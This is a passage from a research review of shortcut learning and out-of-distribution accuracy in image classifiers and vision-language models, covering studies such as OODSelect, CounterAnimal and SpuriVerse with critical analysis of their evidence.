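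They then redrew the ERM results in a more conventional way, with all ten networks on one plot and only the models trained for ten epochs. The falling trends disappeared, and the plot showed the vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues had reported. The two groups' observations are therefore compatible. Finished models from many starting points can form a vertical line even though, for each starting point, the last gains in ID accuracy reduce OOD accuracy.

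The two-feature example also gives a rise followed by a fall when the shortcut keeps half its strength. Accuracy on the shifted data improves with a moderate weight on the shortcut but declines if the weight grows further. For real data, Teney and colleagues propose a similar ordering of patterns by the size of the shift. Under a mild shift, such as ImageNet to ImageNetV2, most cues still work and the line rises. As the shift grows, more cues become misleading, so the line first breaks up and then slopes downward. Under an extreme shift, nothing the models learned is useful, and accuracy is low for all of them. Teney and colleagues call this ordering informal and do not measure the size of each shift.

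They tested five more datasets, this time using standard training methods and recording accuracy after every epoch, and found inverse correlations on four. One of the four contained research-paper abstracts, with training and test papers from different periods. Another was Waterbirds, where an inverse correlation is much less surprising because its creators planted the misleading cue. Excluding Waterbirds and including the tissue slides, at most four datasets with inverse correlations have a natural shift.

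If OOD accuracy can fall as ID accuracy rises, choosing a model by its ID accuracy can be a serious mistake. In the two-feature example, the model with the highest ID accuracy is in the last row. Choosing it lowers OOD accuracy by 1.2 points when the shortcut keeps half its strength, and by 20.3 points when the shortcut reverses. The same problem affects comparisons of mitigation methods when researchers tune them on data from the training domains, as with IRM on Coloured MNIST.

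Teney and colleagues find the same flaw in a study by Lynch and colleagues, which reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. Lynch and colleagues tuned every method for ID accuracy and got 98–99% from all of them, so a correlation would have been very hard to detect.

The experiment on tissue slides shows that an inverse correlation can occur on a well-known natural dataset, but it is weaker evidence of how often practitioners will encounter one. The clearest patterns came from classifiers that the researchers had deliberately made different from one another, and only the last layer varied. They acknowledge that the frequency is hard to estimate. They also leave to later work whether models at different points on the plot use different features, so the shortcut remains an inferred cause. A difference in staining between hospitals would be an obvious candidate for that shortcut.

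### Averages over mixed images

A shortcut can hold on some images in a natural test set and reverse on others. Suppose that in the two-feature example the shortcut keeps its full strength on three-quarters of the test images and reverses at half strength on the rest. The model that gives the shortcut full weight scores 85.1% overall, compared with 84.1% for the model that ignores it. But on the quarter of images where the shortcut reverses, the full-weight model scores only 63.8%, while the other model still scores 84.1%.

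Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such hidden parts in real test sets. Earlier methods for finding problem groups mostly depend on labels such as a patient's age or the location of a camera. Their method, OODSelect, uses only the record of which models got which images right. It works as follows:

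1. Train a large number of varied models on the same training data. Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 per dataset, from old networks such as AlexNet to vision transformers, with different settings and with or without pretraining.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out ID data and put it on the probit scale.
3. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each shifted image. Enter 1 if the model classified the image correctly and 0 if it didn't.
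4. Decide how many images to select, $S$, and give each image $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1. A model's accuracy on the selection is the weighted average of its row.
5. Adjust the weights by gradient descent until the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the selection is as low as possible.
6. Repeat for other values of $S$.

The quantity to minimise in the fifth step is

$$\operatorname{corr}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}},\ \mathrm{acc}^{\,s}_{\text{OOD}}\bigr)+\lambda\Bigl(S-\sum_j s_j\Bigr)^2,$$

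where the last term keeps the number of selected images close to $S$. The search can't guarantee the best possible subset, and a subset with a negative correlation need not exist.

In the chest X-ray dataset, models were trained on four collections to distinguish scans with an abnormal finding from scans with none, then tested on a fifth collection. Across all 71,433 test scans, ID and OOD accuracy had a correlation of 0.86. On a selected 55,000 of those scans (77%), the correlation was −0.60 according to the paper's main text and −0.46 according to its appendix.

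The next table, based on the appendix figures, shows the largest selection for each dataset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. Salaudeen and colleagues use −0.3 as the cutoff between a weak correlation and accuracy on the inverse line. The last column is for the same number of items, taken from those that models misclassified most often.

| Test data | Selected items | Correlation, all items | Correlation, selected items | Rank correlation, selected items | Correlation, most misclassified items |
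|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 of 71,433 | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| Online comments | 25,000 of 52,823 | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 |
| Tissue slides, one new hospital | 35,000 of 129,838 | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.92 |
| Tissue slides, another new hospital | 60,000 of 146,722 | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| VLCS | 800 of 2,656 | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| Terra Incognita | 1,500 of 6,122 | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 | −0.22 |
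| PACS (sketches) | 250 of 3,929 | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Three-quarters of the X-rays can have a negative correlation even though the whole set has a strongly positive one. If the better of two models is 2 points worse on the selected 77% of scans and 20 points better on the other 23%, it is about 3 points better overall. A negative correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises, not how far it falls, so even a strong one doesn't have to mean a large loss for those patients.

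PACS is the weakest case. Only 6% of its sketches show the reversal, and the rank correlation on them is positive. The rank correlation is also positive for one of the two hospitals. Salaudeen and colleagues write that their conclusions hold when they use ranks instead of Pearson's coefficient, but this is true for only five of the seven rows. In the other two, a minority of unusual models probably made Pearson's coefficient negative.

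### What a chosen subset can prove

An obvious objection is that Salaudeen and colleagues picked the images to reverse the correlation, so the reversal is unsurprising. With thousands of images to choose from, a search could find some on which the better models did poorly by chance.

The study addresses this form of the objection by reporting correlations only for models that played no part in the selection. It used 60% of the models for the search, another 20% to choose the search's settings, and the remaining 20% for the reported correlations. A pattern that arose by chance in the first group would not recur in the last. Random selections of the same size kept the positive correlation of the full set (0.84 for 55,000 X-rays). A stricter test assigned each architecture family entirely to either the search or the final check, so a selection made with, say, ResNets had to work on vision transformers.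 The negative correlation on the X-rays weakened but did not disappear.

The selected images therefore have in common that models with higher ID accuracy get them wrong more often. A shortcut would cause this, but other things might too.

Difficulty is one of them, and the last column of the table is meant to test for it. On the X-rays, the comments and the slides from the first hospital, the correlation stayed strongly positive for equally large sets of the most misclassified items, so difficulty doesn't explain the reversal. The test is inconclusive on VLCS and Terra Incognita, where the correlations were −0.23 and −0.22 for the hardest images and −0.33 and −0.40 for the selected images. With standard errors of 0.15 to 0.18, these are hard to distinguish. The 7,500 hardest X-rays also had a negative correlation, −0.44. The published figure is exactly 0.00 for many of the smallest sets,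 probably because every model got every image wrong, so accuracy didn't vary.

How unfamiliar the images are seems to matter less. When Salaudeen and colleagues selected the images least like the training data, as measured by CLIP's image representations, the correlation often stayed positive.

A reversal could also occur because a weak model predicts one class too often. In a two-class task, a model that labels almost every scan normal gets nearly all the normal scans right, while a better model gets some of them wrong. A selection of mostly normal scans would then reverse the correlation without any shortcut. The X-ray selection isn't skewed this way, since 39% of its scans are normal, compared with 38% in the full set.

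Wrong labels are harder to rule out. Better models disagree with wrong labels more often, so their measured accuracy on mislabelled images is lower. Something similar happens if two hospitals use different criteria for calling a scan abnormal, and the five X-ray collections do follow different annotation guidelines. Vision-language models, which classify images from a written description without training on the dataset, were also tested, and their accuracies on ID scans and on the selected scans had a correlation of 0.94. If the selected labels were simply wrong, the better of these models should have done worse on them too. The reversal therefore seems to depend on what a model learned from the four training collections, which is consistent with a shortcut but also with a difference in guidelines.

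The most direct evidence for a shortcut would be a description of what the selected images share, and there is some for the X-rays. A category of pleural conditions (those of the lining around the lungs) applied to 68% of the selected scans and 61% of all scans. Patients' sex and race and the presence of support devices also differed by a statistically significant amount. Medical devices are a plausible shortcut, as the chest tubes show. But with 55,000 scans, even a small difference is statistically significant, and a 7-point difference in one category of conditions can't account for a reversal over most of the dataset.

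In Terra Incognita, the selected photographs include infrared shots and partly hidden bobcats, while the excluded ones include bobcats centred in daylight shots. This suggests reliance on daylight, though the evidence is a set of examples rather than a count. Salaudeen and colleagues also had language and vision models propose descriptions of the selected images, but judged the descriptions inconsistent. One proposed description of the PACS sketches was "extreme weather conditions".

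They also support coherence by showing that independently made selections of different sizes shared many more images than random selections would. This overlap shows that the search is stable, but it is only weak evidence that the images share a visible feature, because every search used the same table of right and wrong answers.

The study gives good evidence that a positive correlation can hide large groups of images on which it reverses, but incomplete evidence that shortcuts are the reason. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in the preprint that the positive correlation is "often" an artefact of averaging, but softened this to "can be" in the published version.

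Salaudeen and colleagues disagree with Wenzel and colleagues partly about what counts as harm. They argue that a cue can be harmful even if it improves accuracy over a whole natural test set, because it can still give worse results for the people in some of the images, and because a cue that reflects a historical bias may persist in both the training and test data. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds addresses the same concern, but it only helps if the images are grouped by whether the shortcut holds. On the satellite images that Miller and colleagues studied, accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world followed the line as closely as average accuracy did, but dividing the images by region would not have exposed a shortcut that failed in some places within every region.

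The selections could also be used to test synthetic benchmarks. Salaudeen and colleagues have released them and recommend using the large ones for evaluation. Researchers could check whether the methods that lead on Waterbirds also raise accuracy on the selected X-rays or comments. This would be a fairer test than measuring average accuracy on the full test sets, where using the shortcut may improve the result.

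### When models memorise wrong labels

Errors in the training labels can also break the line. Sanyal and colleagues studied this in two datasets with a planted shortcut, the first of which was a version of Coloured MNIST. They mislabelled a share of the training digits and trained small networks until they fitted every example, including the mislabelled ones. They then tested the networks on correctly labelled digits with a changed link between colour and label. When none or 15% of the training labels were wrong, networks with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy. At 20% and 25%, the relationship was negative.

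The second dataset consisted of satellite images selected so that the region of the world was associated with the label. The test images were the ordinary shifted ones from WILDS. Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned more than 400 networks. Without label errors, the correlation was positive. When they corrupted labels with probability 0.5, the correlation became negative among networks that had memorised the whole training set. It weakened but stayed positive among networks that had not, for instance because they were smaller or had stopped training early.

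A wrong label contradicts the real evidence. If a 3 is mislabelled as a large digit, a network can't learn that label from the digit's shape, so it has to memorise the example through features irrelevant to the task. The more wrong labels there are, the more of these features it uses. They do limited damage on data like the training set, but a shift can change them all at once.

Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. Suppose the classifier uses $k$ irrelevant features, each with a weight between $\tau$ and $M$ in size. The shift changes only those features, by random amounts with spread $\sigma$, and on average pushes against the classifier's weights with strength $\gamma$. If no positive example has a score above $C$, and $C$ is at most $\tau\gamma k$, the shift turns a correct positive prediction into a wrong one with a probability of at least

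$$1-e^{-\Gamma},\qquad \Gamma=\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma-C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}.$$

For example, with the invented values $\tau=M=0.1$, $\gamma=\sigma=1$ and $C=5$, the shift overturns at least 57% of correct positive predictions when there are 60 irrelevant features and at least 99.6% when there are 80.

More training data doesn't necessarily help, because a larger dataset with the same error rate contains more wrong labels to memorise. In a simulation with one useful feature among 300 and 20% of the labels wrong, ID accuracy rose as the dataset grew but OOD accuracy fell, whereas both rose when the labels were clean.

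Label errors are unlikely to be a common reason for a falling line, because reversing the correlation on images took high rates of label error and, for the satellite images, complete memorisation. When the labels were clean, ID and OOD accuracy still rose together on coloured MNIST and the satellite images, even though both had a shortcut planted in the training data. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that a shortcut alone was not enough to reverse the line in these datasets, although the reversals they produced with label errors did depend on one.

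A missing line does not by itself show that a benchmark exposes shortcuts, which complicates Stanford HAI's advice to give priority to benchmarks without accuracy on the line. The work on misspecified benchmarks proves that the line is absent when a shift exposes shortcuts, but it does not prove the converse. The line can also be missing because the shift is too severe for any model, as in some of the dataset pairs that Wenzel and colleagues tested, or because the in-distribution test is too easy to separate the models. Someone choosing a natural test set for shortcuts would still have to identify the cue and check that it no longer predicts the label there.

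## Does the answer change for models trained on web-scale data?

Most of the evidence so far comes from classifiers that learned from at most about a million labelled photographs. Many vision systems now start from a model trained on hundreds of millions or billions of web images and their captions. The best-known is OpenAI's CLIP, which has one network for images and another for text. During training, the two learn to give similar outputs for a picture and its own caption, and dissimilar outputs for mismatched pairs. CLIP can then classify pictures "zero-shot", without any training on the task. The user writes a sentence $t_c$ for each class $c$, such as "a photo of a gull", and CLIP picks the class whose sentence best matches the image $x$:

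$$\hat y(x)=\arg\max_c\ \cos\bigl(f(x),\,g(t_c)\bigr),$$

where $f$ is the image network and $g$ the text network.

### What web-scale training does to the two kinds of test

ID and OOD accuracy have a clear meaning only if we know what the training data contain. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R are out-of-distribution for a classifier trained on ImageNet's photographs, but the web is full of sketches and cartoons. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin et al., 2024) cites earlier evidence that CLIP's training data include material from such test sets. CLIP may therefore do well on sketches because it is robust to a new style or because it learned from many sketches.

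A zero-shot model never sees the Waterbirds training set, so it can't learn the shortcut planted there. If it relies on the background, it must have learned that from the web. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) found this reliance in OpenAI's CLIP, which recognised 88.3% of waterbirds over water but only 70.1% over land, and 99.1% of landbirds over land but 90.5% over water.

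Waterbirds therefore measures something different for zero-shot models. When a network is fine-tuned on the dataset, its worst-group accuracy shows how readily it picks up a new cue. Testing zero-shot CLIP on the same synthetic images reveals a cue that it already uses and that nobody deliberately put in its training data. ImageNet-9 does much the same for ImageNet classifiers.

### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

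CLIP models drop about 6 points in accuracy on ImageNetV2, while standard ImageNet models drop about 12. CLIP attracted attention partly because years of work on robustness methods had not achieved such an improvement. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of the smaller drop: the number of training images, the choice of those images, the use of captions in training, the use of written prompts at test time, and the training objective.

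Taori and colleagues had already ruled out the number of images as an explanation by training on fractions of ImageNet. To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network on the photographs and captions with CLIP's method, and another on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. On most of the shifted test sets, the two kinds of model followed the same line, and neither came close to OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

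They then took YFCC, a captioned image collection on which CLIP training does produce robustness, and removed nearly all the language. They first trained a network on the images alone, then trained it as an ordinary classifier on the 11% of images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under distribution shift, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on all the captions.

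Trying over a hundred prompt variations raised effective robustness only as much as mixing in random guesses would. Training on ImageNet images with objectives like CLIP's added little or no robustness. That left the choice of training images as the main cause of the robustness.

Fang and colleagues credit the greater diversity of web images, but they compared whole datasets and didn't vary diversity alone. They also measured in-distribution accuracy on ImageNet, and Shi and colleagues later found that most of this kind of advantage disappears after accounting for accuracy on data like each model's own training set.

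The advantage is also easy to lose. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 models on images where a spurious cue was strong and images where it was weak. Adding a final layer trained on ImageNet to CLIP's frozen image network significantly reduced its effective robustness. Training on a labelled dataset can thus bring shortcuts back even when the underlying features stay the same.

### Mitigation methods that preserve pretraining

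The specialised methods in the original DomainBed comparison did not clearly beat ERM, but newer ones do when they start from CLIP. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) asked in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* whether these methods learn something new from DomainBed or mostly preserve what CLIP had already learned.

For each test picture, they measured the cosine similarity between the picture and its label before any fine-tuning. They discarded pictures below 0.15, where many labels were wrong, and above 0.4, where the picture often contained the class name as text. They treated the remaining pictures as well learned if the similarity was above 0.21 and as poorly learned if it was not. The table gives average accuracy over five DomainBed datasets.

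| Method | Well-learned pictures | Poorly learned pictures | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% | 71.5% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% | 65.5% |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% | 65.0% |
| Averaging weights over training | 79.8% | 53.0% | 73.6% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% | 78.1% |
| Training on the test domain too | 91.0% | 75.8% | 86.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning (ERM) made CLIP worse, so ERM is now a weaker baseline. CORAL still did no better than ERM, as on WILDS. The best single method, CLIPood, keeps the fine-tuned weights and outputs close to the original ones. It beat ERM by 12.6 points, but beat CLIP without fine-tuning by only 6.6.

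CLIPood also beat ERM by 10 points on the poorly learned pictures, so preserving pretraining isn't the whole explanation. Those pictures are partly harder, since even with training on the test domain, accuracy was 15 points lower on them. But on poorly learned wildlife photographs, the best combination of methods reached only 24.9%, compared with 83.2% for training on the test domain, so these methods left much unlearned.

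Teterwak and colleagues also searched LAION-400M, CLIP's training data in their experiments, for the picture most similar to each test picture. The similarity between the two pictures predicted accuracy only weakly. A much better predictor was how well CLIP had linked the test picture to its label, though measuring this is close to measuring zero-shot accuracy in advance. So for a web-scale model, we can't tell whether a test is easy just from knowing that the training data contained similar pictures.

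These results weaken the case for choosing a method by its Waterbirds performance. A method can do well on Waterbirds by stopping a network from learning a planted cue, whereas much of the gain on DomainBed now comes from not damaging a network that is already good.

### Shortcuts learned from the web

Researchers designed the ImageNet variants with ImageNet classifiers in mind. Wang and colleagues argue that these tests can miss shortcuts that CLIP learned from its own training data, and they built CounterAnimal to find those shortcuts.

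"A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features" used 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a wildlife observation site. The researchers removed unclear pictures and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They ran one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, and kept the 45 animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. For each animal, the background with the highest accuracy became the easy group and the one with the lowest became the hard group. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% in trees.

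The photographs are real, but their selection makes the first model's drop larger than it would be on an ordinary sample. Other models are a fairer test:

| Model | Training data | Easy group | Hard group | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used for selection) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's collection | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
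| VGG-11 | ImageNet | 73.4% | 56.1% | 17.3 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 81.8% | 68.2% | 13.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B, a filtered collection | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Every CLIP model, including those trained on other data, did worse on the hard group. Larger models and models trained on carefully filtered data had smaller drops, but more data alone helped little.

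Surprisingly, ImageNet models were more robust than CLIP on CounterAnimal. But when we compare models with similar accuracy on the easy group, as in the last three pairs of rows, the ImageNet models' accuracy falls only 2 to 4 points less than CLIP's. Some of that advantage could come from selecting the photographs by a CLIP model's mistakes. ImageNet-A, which was selected by ResNet-50's mistakes, is unusually hard for ResNet-50. CounterAnimal is good evidence that CLIP's lead on ImageNet variants doesn't extend to every natural test, but weaker evidence that ImageNet classifiers rely on fewer shortcuts.

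Wang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model with one real feature and one background feature, that training with CLIP's objective learns the background if it is prominent and nearly always agrees with the caption. They checked this with a planted shortcut, training on nine classes of object that each appeared on their own background colour 80% of the time. Fine-tuning CLIP with its own objective gave no meaningful gain in robustness over ordinary fine-tuning, even when the captions named the background colour. This agrees with the conclusion that captions don't provide robustness by themselves.

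### How much of the drop is due to the background?

The hard photographs could differ from the easy ones in more than background. For example, a flamingo in the sky has a different pose from one standing in water. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) hid one group of similar image patches at a time from a CLIP model and measured how much this weakened the match between the image and the model's chosen label. If the patches that mattered most lay outside the animal, the paper attributed the error to the background.

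The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, a difference of 14.5 points. Only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors counted as background errors, or about 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones, so background errors account for only about 1.4 points of the difference. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as jaguars and cheetahs.

This method may undercount, though. If snow helps a model tell a polar bear from other bears, the model can fail on grass while still looking only at the bear. Removing the background avoids this problem. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) isolated the animal before classifying it, and the gap between the groups stayed at around 10 and 6 points for two strong CLIP models. Something other than the background must therefore account for much of the gap in those models.

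To control the background, Agarwal and colleagues made a synthetic test called COVAR. They used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings each. Background errors, the failure COVAR was designed to elicit, made up 15.6% of all errors, about twice their share on CounterAnimal's natural photographs.

The published results for COVAR and CounterAnimal have eleven CLIP models in common, so we can check whether the synthetic test predicts the natural one. Accuracy on COVAR's changed backgrounds correlates at 0.93 with accuracy on CounterAnimal's hard group, but accuracy on CounterAnimal's easy group correlates with hard-group accuracy even more strongly, at 0.99. After controlling for easy-group accuracy, the correlation between COVAR and hard-group accuracy drops to 0.49, which could be chance with so few models. As with ImageNet classifiers, most of the apparent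 agreement comes from better models scoring higher on both benchmarks.

### Synthetic images built from real errors

Most shortcut benchmarks begin with a cue that the designer chose. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, began with mistakes that a model had already made. Their models are vision-language models that answer written questions about a picture, and they built the SpuriVerse benchmark as follows:

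1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from existing benchmarks. It got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o judged which errors came from a misleading cue and named the cue, leaving 1,717 cases. Human reviewers accepted 194 of these.
3. For each case, an image generator made ten pictures with the cue and ten without it. The correct answer was the same in all of them. If an umbrella had misled the model about the weather, for instance, both sets showed a sunny scene, but only one had an umbrella.
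4. They kept a case if the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 points for at least one of three models. This left 124.

The table shows some of the scores. The ordinary questions are a random sample from the same source benchmarks.

| Model | Real images with the cue | Synthetic images with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
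| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1% | 42.9% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models scored below chance on the real images. GPT-4o's score means little because Yang and colleagues picked questions it had got wrong, but the other scores show that many of the same cues mislead models from different companies.

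Every model did better on the synthetic pictures than on the real ones, so the synthetic scores don't predict how often a model will fail on real pictures. They do help predict which models fail more. The correlation between the two scores, calculated from the published results, is 0.47 across all 15 models and 0.69 across the 14 models other than GPT-4o. For those 14, it is 0.71 after controlling for accuracy on ordinary questions, so general ability doesn't explain it.

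This is better evidence for synthetic shortcut tests than anything from Waterbirds or Coloured MNIST. But the synthetic images copy known failures, and each real image has the same question and answer options as its synthetic versions, so a model that favours one option because of the wording would fail on both.

Not all 124 cases are shortcuts in the strict sense, either. In 37% of them, the model attended to the most prominent thing in the picture instead of the one in the question, which can happen without any misleading correlation in the training data.

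### Fine-tuning on some shortcuts and testing on others

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned two open models on most of the cases and tested them on held-out shortcuts. The table gives averages over five random splits, each with about 25 real test images.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama, unseen shortcuts | Qwen, unseen shortcuts | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
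| None | 41.6% | 35.2% | 73.4% | 81.2% |
| Real images with the cue | 59.2% | 45.6% | 66.5% | 81.4% |
| Synthetic images with the cue | 80.0% | 78.4% | 56.8% | 67.2% |
| Synthetic and ordinary images | 71.2% | 64.8% | 64.7% | 74.5% |

Training on synthetic pictures roughly doubled accuracy on real images with unfamiliar shortcuts. It may have worked better than training on real images partly because there were ten times as many synthetic pictures. It also lowered scores on ordinary questions by 14 to 17 points, and adding ordinary images to the training data reduced this loss but did not remove it.

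Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of attending to the whole scene, and that they had needed shortcuts to do well on ordinary questions. But the models could instead have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, because the answer that the cue suggests is wrong in all the synthetic training pictures. That would help on new shortcut questions and hurt on ordinary ones, where the obvious answer is usually right. Adding the matching pictures without the cue to the fine-tuning data would help distinguish the two explanations.

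Simply warning a model about misleading features hurt its performance on ordinary questions less. The warning raised GPT-4o's score on the real images from 16.1% to 41.9% and lowered its score on ordinary questions by only 2 points.

### Results from 2026

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 zero-shot CLIP-style models. The rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and worst-group accuracy was 0.68 on CelebA but only 0.27 on UrbanCars, the synthetic dataset with two planted cues. Two models with 83% ImageNet accuracy had worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2% on UrbanCars. UrbanCars results correlated moderately with the amount of training data (0.41) but almost not at all with the number of parameters (0.05).

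UrbanCars clearly measures something that ImageNet accuracy doesn't, but it may not be reliance on shortcuts. These models never trained on UrbanCars, and a model that calls too many cars "urban" whatever the background would also have a low worst-group score. Sarridis and colleagues don't compare the UrbanCars scores with accuracy under a natural shift, so we can't tell whether the extra information helps predict that accuracy.

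Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, make that kind of comparison using models that answer whether an object is present in a picture. To measure reliance on context, they erase an object from a photograph but leave the things that usually accompany it, for example removing a keyboard but leaving the desk. They then ask the model whether the object is there. They take the error rate on this question and subtract the error rate for an unrelated absent object in the same edited picture, which removes the effects of the editing and of a general tendency to answer yes.

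This score, measured on 100 edited images, predicted which of 18 models would report absent objects in unedited photographs (rank correlation 0.78). The correlation was 0.77 after controlling for the tendency to answer yes. Ordinary accuracy is unlikely to explain the correlation, because the models' rankings on questions about random objects and on questions about objects the scene suggested were nearly unrelated (−0.15).

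A similar score for written words predicted which models would be misled by real handwritten stickers naming the wrong object. The correlation was 0.76 across 30 models and 0.93 across the nine that Mohammad and Younis had not used to design the score. On DASH-B, which contains web images chosen because they make models report absent objects, context reliance predicted errors less well (0.59) than the tendency to answer yes did (0.70).

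They also used the scores to choose a model for new data. If $E_f$ is model $f$'s error on the original questions, $R_{fj}$ its reliance on cue $j$, and $d_j$ the share of new questions on which that cue misleads, the predicted error is

$$E_f+\sum_j R_{fj}\,d_j.$$

Suppose, in an invented example with one cue, that model A has an original error of 5% and a reliance of 40 points, while model B has an original error of 10% and a reliance of 5 points. If the cue misleads on 2% of questions, the predicted error is 5.8% for A and 10.1% for B. If it misleads on 80%, the predicted error is 37% for A and 14% for B. B has the lower predicted error when the cue misleads on more than one question in seven.

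On two collections of new photographs where 80% of the questions were misleading, choosing by this formula instead of by original error cut the chosen model's error from 30.4% to 18.8%. Mohammad and Younis had registered their prediction of this improvement in advance. They had also predicted a gain on a third collection, COCO, but found essentially none (6.4% against 6.6%), because nearly every model answered its misleading questions correctly. On test sets of random questions, where only about 2% were misleading, both methods led to the same choice from the main group of candidate models.

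A synthetic score was therefore useful when it measured a cue that often misled models in the real photographs. Mohammad and Younis estimated how often this happened with a detector, which they had to calibrate on 650 to 1,200 labelled examples from each collection. They tested only open models, so their results don't cover the strongest commercial systems.

Reliance on context also did not reliably predict reliance on text (correlation −0.34, 95% confidence interval −0.76 to 0.20), so a model that resists misleading scenery may still follow a misleading label.
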